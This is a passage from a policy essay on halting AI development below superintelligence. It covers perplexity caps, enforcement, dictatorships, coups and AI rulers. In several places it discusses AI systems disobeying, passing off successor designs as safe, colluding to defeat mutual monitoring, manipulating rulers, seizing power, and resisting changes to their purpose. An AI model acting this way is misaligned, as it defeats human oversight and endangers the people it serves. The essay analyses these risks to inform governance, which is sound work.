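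In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of these properties. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, such as an oracle that can answer hard questions on any subject but never acts. Aguirre would allow these if people stayed in charge of important decisions. If a system acts by itself, he wants its makers to state the chance that it will exceed its permitted scope and to justify that number, ideally with a mathematical proof. When he wrote, such proofs were possible only for simple properties of short programs.

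Aguirre would also cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the running of a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. By McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the compute that the training cap would allow, so most of the restriction would have to come from the rule about the three properties. That rule has become more demanding since Aguirre proposed it in 2025, when he could still write that most AI systems left the key decisions to people. The leading systems now work as agents on many kinds of task, and governments that adopted the rule today might have to withdraw some of them or take away their autonomy.

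Plan A's ceiling, at the level of top human experts, would let people keep much more. To enforce it, governments would have to test what each system can do, and AI abilities are uneven, or "spiky", as Alexander calls them in Astral Codex Ten. He expects that an AI that beats experts in some contest will win by being vastly superhuman in some ways while remaining incompetent in others. A ceiling on average ability could therefore admit a system that was already superhuman at hacking or AI research. Governments could set a separate ceiling for each ability, but they would then have to make exceptions for useful superhuman skills such as predicting protein shapes.

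### OpenAI's perplexity limit

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from pretraining. He wants companies to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

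Suppose a sentence continues with two particular words, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of *N* words, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i*,

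perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that on OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

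He proposes that developers agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit. This plan is meant to pace development, but a lasting stop could use the same measurements and keep the limit fixed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but had three objections to this one. The most basic was that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the scale of overall ability that Anthropic uses, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against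 149 for o3, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every word that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. Auditors would notice that, but they might argue for months about subtler changes.

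One such change is in how a model divides up text. Models read tokens, which are often only parts of words. If a word is one token and the model gives it a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If the same word is split into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, the perplexity per token is 2, although the model has predicted the word no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct for.

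Kaplan's other worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides perplexity, Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

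The record since 2023 supports his first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training, and a cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of it. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would slow companies more today than it would have then.

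In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to estimate how much models improve without better pretraining. Among models with equally good pretraining, later ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while the best open models overall gained 13.3. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap made post-training the only way to compete.

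Larsen and colleagues would accept the cap anyway, as a standard that companies could tighten later. But they suspect that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. If they are right, the cap would not be enough for a lasting stop.

| Line | What inspectors would check | What could slip past |
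|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and how long they run | Better training methods |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Software that turns a tool into an agent |
| Top human experts | Results on tests of ability | Superhuman skills in a few fields, and very large numbers of copies |
| Perplexity | Predictions of unseen text | Post-training, and deliberately worse scores |

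A stop could combine these lines. For example, Kaplan's extra measures would catch a model that improved through post-training, and a compute cap would limit how capable a model could become if a company gamed the tests. Governments would still have to decide what to do when a model crossed some lines but not others. A cautious rule would stop a model as soon as it crossed any of them.

### What can improve when training stops

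Even if governments went further than any of these proposals and banned all new training, people could still get more out of existing models.

The cost of running ordinary AI would probably fall. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies of an AI worker would pay for 13,000 a year later and about 2.2 million after three years. A ban on training would slow the decline, because part of it comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. Faster chips and more efficient software would continue to cut costs unless the ban covered them too.

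Programmers could also build better tools around a model. A model that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody writes a program that carries out its answers and reports the results back to it. Access to search engines, laboratory equipment and its own saved notes would let it do still more. Aguirre favours composite systems made of several AI components and ordinary software, in which only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. He thinks people could follow what passes between the parts and so keep control. But somebody else could connect the same parts without the human checks. Governments would therefore have to license whole systems as well as models, and they could not do this for systems built on a model whose weights anyone can download.

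AI could also advance by running in more copies. A million copies of an expert-level AI could divide up a problem, check one another's work and run through the night. Together they might outperform any human at almost everything, which would meet the usual definition of superintelligence if they counted as one system. The gain would be less than a millionfold, because many problems cannot be split up and copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Aguirre's cap on the compute used to run a system would limit the size of each one, but inspectors would need a rule for when to count several systems as one.

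The most serious possibility is that permitted AI does AI research. Cheaper copies and better tools get more work out of the same model, but research could produce the design for a much better one. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limiting research is crucial because companies that obey a cap on their models will keep accumulating methods. If another country stole those methods, the pause would probably end suddenly.

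Larsen and colleagues would limit progress in pretraining methods for the same reason. They add that unused methods do harm only if the burst of progress after the limit is lifted outweighs the time gained, and that a permanent limit would cause no such burst.

### Millions of experts at work

Plan A would give the world many millions of expert-level AIs years before it allowed superintelligence. One reader objected that this is impossible, because if millions of AIs as good as top human experts spent years on science and engineering, superintelligence would arrive long before 2040, and probably within a few years. The reader compared them to a million digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and said these would not stay within anybody's political order.

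A member of the plan's team questioned who would build superintelligence under the deal, since legal research would be regulated and public, and a covert project would struggle to use the legal AIs without being noticed. A covert project would also have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The team's best guess was that there was a 10% chance of such a project secretly building AI better than top experts in every field before 2040, and about a 50% chance of the deal collapsing or badly weakening by then.

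Expert AIs would not inevitably produce superintelligence, because knowing how to do research does not give anyone the chips or the permission to do it. Millions of human scientists already work under rules about what they may study. If the AIs obeyed their instructions, a government could put them to work on medicine, housing and energy and forbid them to improve AI.

The reader replied that the AIs would not obey for long, even with extensive regulation and transparency. Another participant described how this might happen. An AI asked to help with safety research could hand over a design for its successor, with a plausible explanation of why it was safe, and nobody would understand the design well enough to object. Governments could refuse any design that human scientists could not explain. Plan A would also have AIs from rival companies monitor one another, but that would fail if most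 of them shared hidden aims and covered for each other.

Even with obedient AIs, it would be hard to define what counts as AI research. Doctors would want them to study the brain, and the findings might suggest more efficient designs for AI. Mathematicians would want better methods of optimisation, which AI training relies on. Engineers would want faster chips for weather forecasts. A rule that allowed all this work would let the methods for superintelligence accumulate as by-products, but a stricter rule would block some of it. Governments could keep the most sensitive findings secret, but then only a few people could check what the AIs had done.

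### Life in the frozen world

Even if ordinary AI stayed ordinary, people would have to remain content with it for the halt to last. Aguirre thinks they would lose "surprisingly little" by forgoing superintelligence. In his view, companies have only begun to use existing systems' abilities, and many of the most useful scientific tools are narrow ones that a ban on superintelligence need not cover. Biologists and chemists could use these tools to develop treatments faster. He accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without superintelligence, and calls this "a real cost".

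Adoption takes time, so AI would keep bringing economic benefits for years after it stopped improving. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that personal computers became invaluable for most jobs about 20 years before most jobs used them. He gives even odds that AI capable of 90% of knowledge work would take more than ten years to do half of it. A government that stopped AI development at that level would still see rapid growth, and could present the stop as time to adopt the AI people already had.

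Aguirre expects the same growth to displace many workers over several years, and thinks governments would probably need to pay some form of basic income. He also fears more effective scams, floods of fake content, and assistants that manipulate their users for profit. He is only cautiously hopeful that institutions could handle these problems, and people who blamed AI for them might want to restrict ordinary AI further. But Aguirre predicts that companies under a compute cap would make their smaller systems better and more specialised. This would keep the companies in business, but it would also keep moving ordinary AI towards the line.

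### The price of waiting

The strongest pressure to end a stop may come from people who are ill or growing old. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, at least a fifth of the people alive at the start of a 30-year stop would die before it ended. Ordinary AI might save some of them, but some people would believe that superintelligence could have saved nearly all of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everybody now alive will die of something. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below

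1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it counts against a permanent stop but not against waiting until superintelligence is safer. When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, the best course under many of his assumptions is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

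The argument covers only people who are alive today. Anyone who also cares about later generations has much more to lose from extinction and comparatively little to lose from a delay. The 97% figure is also based on the assumption that the thousandth extra year of life is worth as much as the first, though Bostrom tries other assumptions too. A patient can refuse surgery, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf. Aguirre reasons that almost everyone will still get the benefits of superintelligence if people wait until it is safe. That is true of the young, but someone who is 80 may not live long enough.

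Waiting also leaves the world exposed to other disasters. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives rough figures, which he calls "fake numbers", for a 30-year pause. He puts the chance that humanity destroys itself at 5% each for engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and some kind of social decline. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%, not far below his 20% chance of doom from AI. That is about 0.5% a year, five times Carlsmith's estimate for catastrophes from causes other than AI.

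Some of that risk would exist without the stop. A nuclear war could also happen during a race to superintelligence, and the race might provoke one. The whole 14% would be due to stopping only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive safely and prevent these disasters. Ordinary AI could raise or lower the figure. It could help develop vaccines, but Aguirre points out that it could also replace the team of chemists a terrorist would otherwise have to hire. He would therefore restrict which models companies may publish.

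Alexander still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worthwhile, and calls pauses of about five years "no-brainers". At the same yearly rate, five years would carry a risk of about 2.5%, which a modest improvement in AI safety could outweigh. He accepts the longer pause partly because it might make a dictatorship less likely, though others fear it would make one more likely.

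## What part dictatorships and AI rulers would play

Some opponents of a pause fear that AI is already good enough to keep a dictator in power forever, and that stopping before superintelligence would leave the world stuck under dictatorship. Others think dictators would be the first to violate a pause, or that nobody could enforce one without becoming a dictator.

An AI-assisted dictatorship is rule by a person or small group that relies on AI for surveillance, force and administration. An AI ruler is an AI system that itself holds final political authority. Unlike a human dictator, who grows old and depends on at least a few other people, an AI ruler would not age and might eventually need no human help.

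### How dictatorships have ended

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could rule the world for a thousand years or more. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

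Caplan's answer depends on succession. To outlast its founder, a regime needs heirs who still believe in it. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals, and that exposure weakens their belief. The two main dangers he sees are therefore any technology that solves the problem of succession and movement towards world government, which would leave no free countries to compare with.

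80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) lists similar causes: resistance at home, war and succession. Coups belong on the list too, since a ruler's own generals and relatives are often more dangerous than the public. AI could help a ruler against all of these, but not equally.

| How dictatorships end | How AI could help the ruler | What could still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Surveillance finds the organisers early, and AI-controlled weapons fire on crowds when soldiers might refuse | Strikes, as long as the economy needs human workers |
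| Coup | AI watches the generals and ministers, and takes over some of their jobs | The people who maintain and instruct the AI may turn on the ruler |
| Succession | AI helps to choose and supervise an heir, or carries out the ruler's wishes after death | The heir may want something else, or the AI may misread its instructions |
| Defeat in war | AI improves weapons and planning | Rivals have the same AI |

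Surveillance is the most advanced of these. Secret police used to collect more recordings than they could listen to. A language model can go through all of them, so a government that made everyone wear a recording device could identify dissidents before they had met one another.

AI surveillance is too recent for its effects to show up in data on how long regimes last. If protests became rarer where police installed it, that would be evidence that revolts had become harder, but it would be little evidence about coups or succession.

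### Permanent dictatorship with ordinary AI

Countries sometimes move between freedom and dictatorship, in either direction. If AI only stopped dictatorships from becoming free, free countries would become dictatorships one at a time and never recover. When 80,000 Hours wrote its longer article on lasting totalitarianism, V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classed about half the world's countries as autocracies, and the world had become slightly less democratic over the previous 20 years.

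A simple model shows how fast this could happen. It starts with 90 democracies and 90 dictatorships, and the rates are invented.

| Democracies that fall each year | Dictatorships that end each year | Democracies after 30 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 73 | 51 | 40 |
| 1% | None | 67 | 33 | 12 |
| 2% | None | 49 | 12 | 2 |

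If AI makes dictatorships four times as durable, the number of democracies eventually settles at 36. It falls towards zero only if AI makes dictatorships permanent. Even then, most democracies in the third row survive a 30-year stop. The fear is therefore much more serious for a stop meant to last centuries than for the 10 to 50 years that Kokotajlo, Bourgon and Alexander discuss. The last row shows that how well democracies protect themselves also matters, because AI could help an elected leader become a dictator as well as help an existing dictator stay in power.

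Whether ordinary AI could make a dictatorship permanent depends on how capable the AI is. With today's AI, a ruler can watch far more people than before but still needs soldiers, mechanics, tax collectors and engineers. Those who run the army and the treasury expect a share of the government's income and can withdraw their support if they don't get it. Plan A expects that by the late 2030s, AI at the level of top human experts, combined with robots, could do most of these jobs. A government that got its income from machines would have little to fear from a strike and could pay its supporters without taxing anyone. People who worry about permanent dictatorship therefore have a reason to prefer stopping AI development below that level.

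A stop would also change how free neighbours affect a dictatorship in Caplan's account. A dictatorship that cut itself off during an AI race would fall behind in the most important technology. If everyone's AI had stopped improving, it would lose less by isolating itself, and it could keep its future leaders away from foreign influence. It would still fall behind in other fields, and other countries would still offer refuge and news. A stop enforced by several independent powers would leave dictatorships with this weakness, while a world government would remove it.

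Succession is the hardest problem to solve with ordinary AI. 80,000 Hours considers a ruler who gives an AI control of the army, surveillance and cyber defence, and tells it to keep pursuing certain goals after the ruler's death. The country would then have an AI ruler. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive study that 80,000 Hours knows of on how a ruler could entrench control in this way.

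The goals of such a system could stay the same for a very long time because computers can correct errors in what they store. Suppose the state keeps five copies of the AI's goals, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. If the errors are independent and the computer resets all five each year to match the majority, the goals change only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A human dynasty can't preserve its goals this way because each heir is a different person.

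Preserving the dead ruler's goals would be easier for the AI than applying them to situations he never imagined. Error correction would not remove a misunderstanding that all five copies shared. The AI would also have to defeat opponents who might have equally good AI. Developers still cannot reliably give a model the goals they want, so a dictator who relied on today's AI to rule after his death would be taking a large risk.

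AI could weaken dictatorships too. 80,000 Hours points out that new technology may help people share information and organise resistance, and may also give a ruler too much confidence in central control. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema's Nathan Gardels, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre. Soviet officials could not process it fast enough and made bad decisions, which helped ruin the economy. An AI at the centre might cope, because it improves with more data. But it would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has no courts, free press or elections to correct them. Harari expects such a system to make a terrible mistake eventually.

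Two published estimates of the danger are low. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, a regime that lasts for millennia or for ever, at below 1% over roughly the next century. It thinks that even if technology made such a regime possible, an attempt to create one would have about a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects so many people to resist. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, so the two estimates roughly agree.

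Both figures are guesses, and Caplan's was made long before today's AI. Both also concern domination of much or all of the world. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be a disaster for its people, and this could happen many times without counting towards either estimate.

### Coups that need fewer people

In an AI-enabled coup, AI does much of the work that plotters would otherwise need people to do. A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the government running and technicians to control communications. Any of these people can refuse to take part or warn the authorities.

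If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *r* of refusing or reporting it, the chance that it stays intact is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is 1%, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding. A plot that needs 100 has a 37% chance, and one that needs 10 has a 90% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, but the calculation shows why needing fewer people matters so much.

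Plotters could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey every order. An engineer might secretly train a military AI to obey someone other than its official commander. The leaders of an AI project could keep their best system to themselves and use it to plan a takeover before anyone else had one as good.

A stop would help most with the last of these, because no project could get far ahead without violating the stop. Plan A would go further by making companies publish how they train their models. A stop would do less about a president who replaced the army with robots, because ordinary AI might be able to control them. Governments could require people to stay in important military and police posts, let rival institutions test official AI systems for hidden loyalties, and train those systems to refuse illegal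 orders. A stop would give testers years to study models that are now out of date within months.

A coup of this kind could also end with an AI ruler. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few people to watch over it. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters might already have removed everyone who could stop it from keeping power.

### Would dictators break the stop?

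Dictatorships have some advantages in running a covert project. They can spend heavily on it without asking a parliament, they have no free press or opposition to expose it, and they can punish informers severely. Scher expects whistleblowers to be among the best sources on secret AI research, and fewer people are likely to take that risk where the police read everything they write. Surveillance AI that is still allowed under the stop would therefore help a dictator hide banned research.

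The type of government matters less for verification methods that do not depend on informers. Inspectors can count chips as they leave a factory, wherever the buyer is. A large covert project uses the same amount of electricity under any type of government. An agreement with a dictatorship would have to rely more on these methods and on guaranteed access for inspectors.

Democracies can also keep military secrets, and they can abandon agreements when their leaders change, as the United States did when it left the nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president. A dictator who wants a stop can maintain it for decades without having to win elections, but the dictator's death could end the policy as suddenly.

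Harari's advice to dictators is "Don't rush to embrace AI," and his reason for it might also lead them to want a stop short of superintelligence. An autocrat's greatest fear has always been a subordinate who becomes too powerful to control, and an advanced AI would be one. Harari told Gardels that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

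An AI could take over a dictatorship without leading a rebellion, because whoever controls the person who makes every decision controls the state. Harari thinks autocrats tend to be paranoid and easy to manipulate, as generations of courtiers discovered, and that an AI would quickly learn to manipulate them. He has also said that an algorithm could take over far more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. He thinks the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

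Harari's argument is about AI in general, so it could discourage dictators from using ordinary AI as well, but it gives them most reason to avoid superintelligence. A ruler can use a surveillance system on the public and still have people check its reports on ministers, but nobody could check the advice of a system far cleverer than the ruler and all his advisers. Since ordinary AI strengthens a dictator's position, a secure one might be quite happy to stop short of superintelligence, which threatens it.

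Racing stops being worthwhile once the risk of failure exceeds the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from failure. For a dictator, failure includes any outcome in which the AI, or the people who run it, push him aside. Such an outcome is more likely than extinction, so he faces a higher risk than his country does. If he thinks losing power would be four times as bad as victory would be good, he should hold back once the risk passes 20%.

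A dictator who expects to lose power soon has less to lose. If he would lose only half as much from failure as he would gain from victory, he should race to build superintelligence whenever the risk of failure is below about 67%. An ageing ruler who hopes superintelligence will extend his life might reason the same way. Harari's argument is therefore reassuring about a secure government, but much less so about a desperate one. It also assumes that the ruler sees the danger, and a dictator's advisers may be afraid to tell him.

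### Policing the whole world

If superintelligence eventually became so easy to build that a small group could do it in secret, an agreement among governments would no longer be enough. Each government would also have to stop every such group on its territory, and a single country that refused to do so would ruin the effort. If one person in a million wanted to build it regardless of the consequences, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. To keep the chance that any of them succeeded below 10%, the police would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.9987%.

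The obvious way to get near that figure would be to watch everyone. People would wear devices with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings, and officers would review whatever it flagged. At $140 per person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officers would have to review about 80,000 false alarms a day. An authority with the power to impose the system on every country would amount to a world government, at least in this field.

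A global institution able to keep the world from building superintelligence would also have the tools a totalitarian government would want. Caplan warns on Econlib that exaggerated fear of disaster could become the reason for creating a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats. He thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. 80,000 Hours shares part of this worry. It says a totalitarian movement could capture a global institution from within, as such movements have captured democracies, and no outside power would remain to oppose it. But it also thinks the world might need institutions with strong enforcement powers, and says it does not know how to balance that need against the risk.

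Caplan's warning is a weaker objection to a stop in its early years. While frontier training still needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch factories and data centres without monitoring private conversations. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China each a veto, and Plan A has no global regulator. Either plan would leave several independent powers in the world, which would preserve the outside pressure that Caplan considers important.

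Enforcement gets harder as better methods cut the number of chips a training run needs. If governments let that continue, they would have to watch more and more people to enforce the same rule. They could instead restrict research, which would mean supervising thousands of specialists but would leave everyone else alone. For people who fear a surveillance state, this is probably the strongest argument for including research in a stop, even though interviewing scientists and banning publications look illiberal.

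If research restrictions failed and superintelligence became possible on a few ordinary computers, governments might face a much worse choice, between a lasting stop and a free society. Bourgon's estimate of 10 to 20 years reflects the same technical worry. Governments could avoid this choice by setting an end date for the stop or being willing to abandon it, but they would then face superintelligence.

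### An AI that keeps the ban

An AI could also do the enforcing. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a system that would protect humanity from dangerous technology for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create a good superintelligence. Goertzel thinks that halting technology isn't feasible, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage, and that government regulators are too slow to keep up. Kurzweil and others had suggested giving up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubts that anyone could enforce even this without an AI.

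Goertzel would connect the Nanny to surveillance systems worldwide and give it control of a vast number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the arrival of vastly superhuman AI.

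Goertzel accepts that this would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He admits that much of his personality rebels against the idea, but he compares it to government in general, which he finds unpleasant but necessary.

One objection is that the Nanny might decide to become a dictator for its own benefit. Goertzel answers that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue particular goals has no reason to replace them. Another objection is that any AI would seek power and resources. He replies that this applies to systems that compete with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals. His answer to the problem of stating its goals precisely is weaker. The Nanny would be told to listen when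 thoughtful people said it had misunderstood, but it could misunderstand that instruction too.

AI's development since 2011 has made this weakness more serious. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to have explicit goals written by its designers. He conceded that it might be harder to make a Nanny out of a system whose inner workings its designers understood poorly, and today's leading models are such systems. A safe Nanny would therefore need much of the same research as a safe superintelligence, and if that research were complete, there would be less reason to delay superintelligence.

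Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, but he suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes. By the usual definition that is superintelligence, so a world that built the Nanny would have built one superintelligence and allowed no others, rather than stopping short of it. The Nanny needs to be so clever because it has to recognise dangerous inventions that nobody has seen before, a task Goertzel compares to supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

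A simpler enforcer could use narrow AI to flag suspicious purchases, power use and messages to human police. That would be ordinary AI, and similar systems already exist for ordinary crime. People would decide what to do with its reports, so it would not be an AI ruler. But whoever ran such a system worldwide would have unusual power over everyone else, so it could become the basis of an AI-assisted dictatorship.

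Tom Davidson suggests an option between the two, in which AI systems could destroy a cheat's data centres without human approval. In a footnote to Forethought's essay on dry tinder, he adds that a well-aligned AI might be able to enforce a ban on dangerous methods indefinitely, though he worries that this arrangement could be unstable.

| Enforcer | Would ordinary AI be enough? | Who has the final say |
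|---|---|---|
| AI that reports suspicious chip use to inspectors | Yes | Governments |
| Worldwide police that use narrow AI | Probably, if people investigate what it flags | Whoever runs the police |
| AI that destroys data centres after a breach | Perhaps, if the breach is easy to define | The AI, over one decision |
| AI that keeps a ban on methods indefinitely | Doubtful, because it has to recognise new methods | The AI, over part of science |
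| Goertzel's Nanny | No | The AI, over all dangerous technology |

A system that punishes violations automatically needs little intelligence if it responds to a simple signal, such as a broken seal on a rack of chips. But a government that wanted to cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for a way to deceive it. If the enforcer had to be cleverer than all of them, it might no longer be ordinary AI. False alarms are another danger, because under Plan A each one could destroy much of the economy. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 5%.

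People can limit an enforcer of this kind by giving it only one task and letting several governments jointly switch it off. The switch also weakens the threat, because a country that has cheated will press the others to use it. An enforcer that nobody can switch off makes the threat more convincing, but it is also an AI ruler over the one decision it controls.

### Superintelligence and democracy

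Some people fear that a stop would lead to permanent dictatorship, while *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that superintelligence would probably lead to a global dictatorship, whoever built it and even if it did what its makers wanted. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. A superintelligence would destroy that balance, because whoever controlled it could defeat everyone else.

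The essay describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law requiring DARPA to hand over the system, but could not enforce it. The head of the programme would be a human dictator served by AI, and democracy would continue only if that person allowed it.

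It considers two ways out. The first is for AI to progress slowly, with control spread widely at every step and no new generation strong enough to defeat all the copies of the last one. But frontier models need ever more expensive computers, companies have strong reasons to keep them to themselves, and wide distribution would make misuse easier. The second is a superintelligence that refuses orders to violate people's rights. The law could require developers to train it to protect democracy, and to let auditors inspect that training.

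A superintelligence that protected democracy in this way would have the final say over what governments could do, so it would be an AI ruler, if a restrained one. It would have to resist attempts to change its purpose, so people could not correct a mistake in that purpose. It might also prevent them from adopting a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet.

One reader of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* thought it overstated the danger. Dozens of companies and governments are competing, so several might reach superintelligence at about the same time. Overwhelming military superiority did not allow the United States to establish stable governments in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. People might have predicted that nuclear weapons would bring totalitarian rule, but what followed was dangerous, not totalitarian. The DARPA plot also assumes that everyone inside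 the agency would go along with it, although people have often leaked such plans, sabotaged them or resigned.

These points are good against an AI that amounts to many brilliant researchers in a data centre. It would still need electricity, repairs and human help, and its owner would still depend on the country around it. The points are weaker against a superintelligence with its own robots. American forces in Iraq needed local people to cooperate because they could not do everything themselves. Nuclear weapons do not remove that need, because they can destroy a city but cannot run one. A ruler whose machines could fight, farm and govern would not have the same need.

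If several superintelligences arrive together, power might remain divided, though each country could still become a dictatorship. If one arrives well ahead of the rest, as Aschenbrenner expects, its owner could dominate everyone. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about a domestic coup. Davidson thinks that if Plan A failed and China gained a decisive advantage, the likely result would be a single global dictator, which he calls the worst case for concentration of power. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship.

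### Comparing the two risks

Superintelligence would probably make dictatorships even harder to end than ordinary AI would, and for the same reasons. It would improve surveillance, replace more of the people a ruler depends on, and perhaps solve the problem of succession by keeping the ruler alive. It could also give one government power over all the others, removing the free neighbours that have helped end dictatorships. The argument that the world should hurry past ordinary AI to escape dictatorship works only if the superintelligence will be in good hands or will itself protect people's freedom.

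Superintelligence brings most of its risk of dictatorship at once, when somebody builds it, whereas a stop brings a smaller risk every year it lasts. Suppose a race to superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent global dictatorship, and 30 years of preparation would reduce this to 8%. If the risk during those years were 1% a century, which 80,000 Hours gives as an upper figure, waiting would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk and remove 2. If ordinary AI made permanent dictatorship ten times as likely as that, waiting would add about 3 points and would no longer be worthwhile on these grounds alone.

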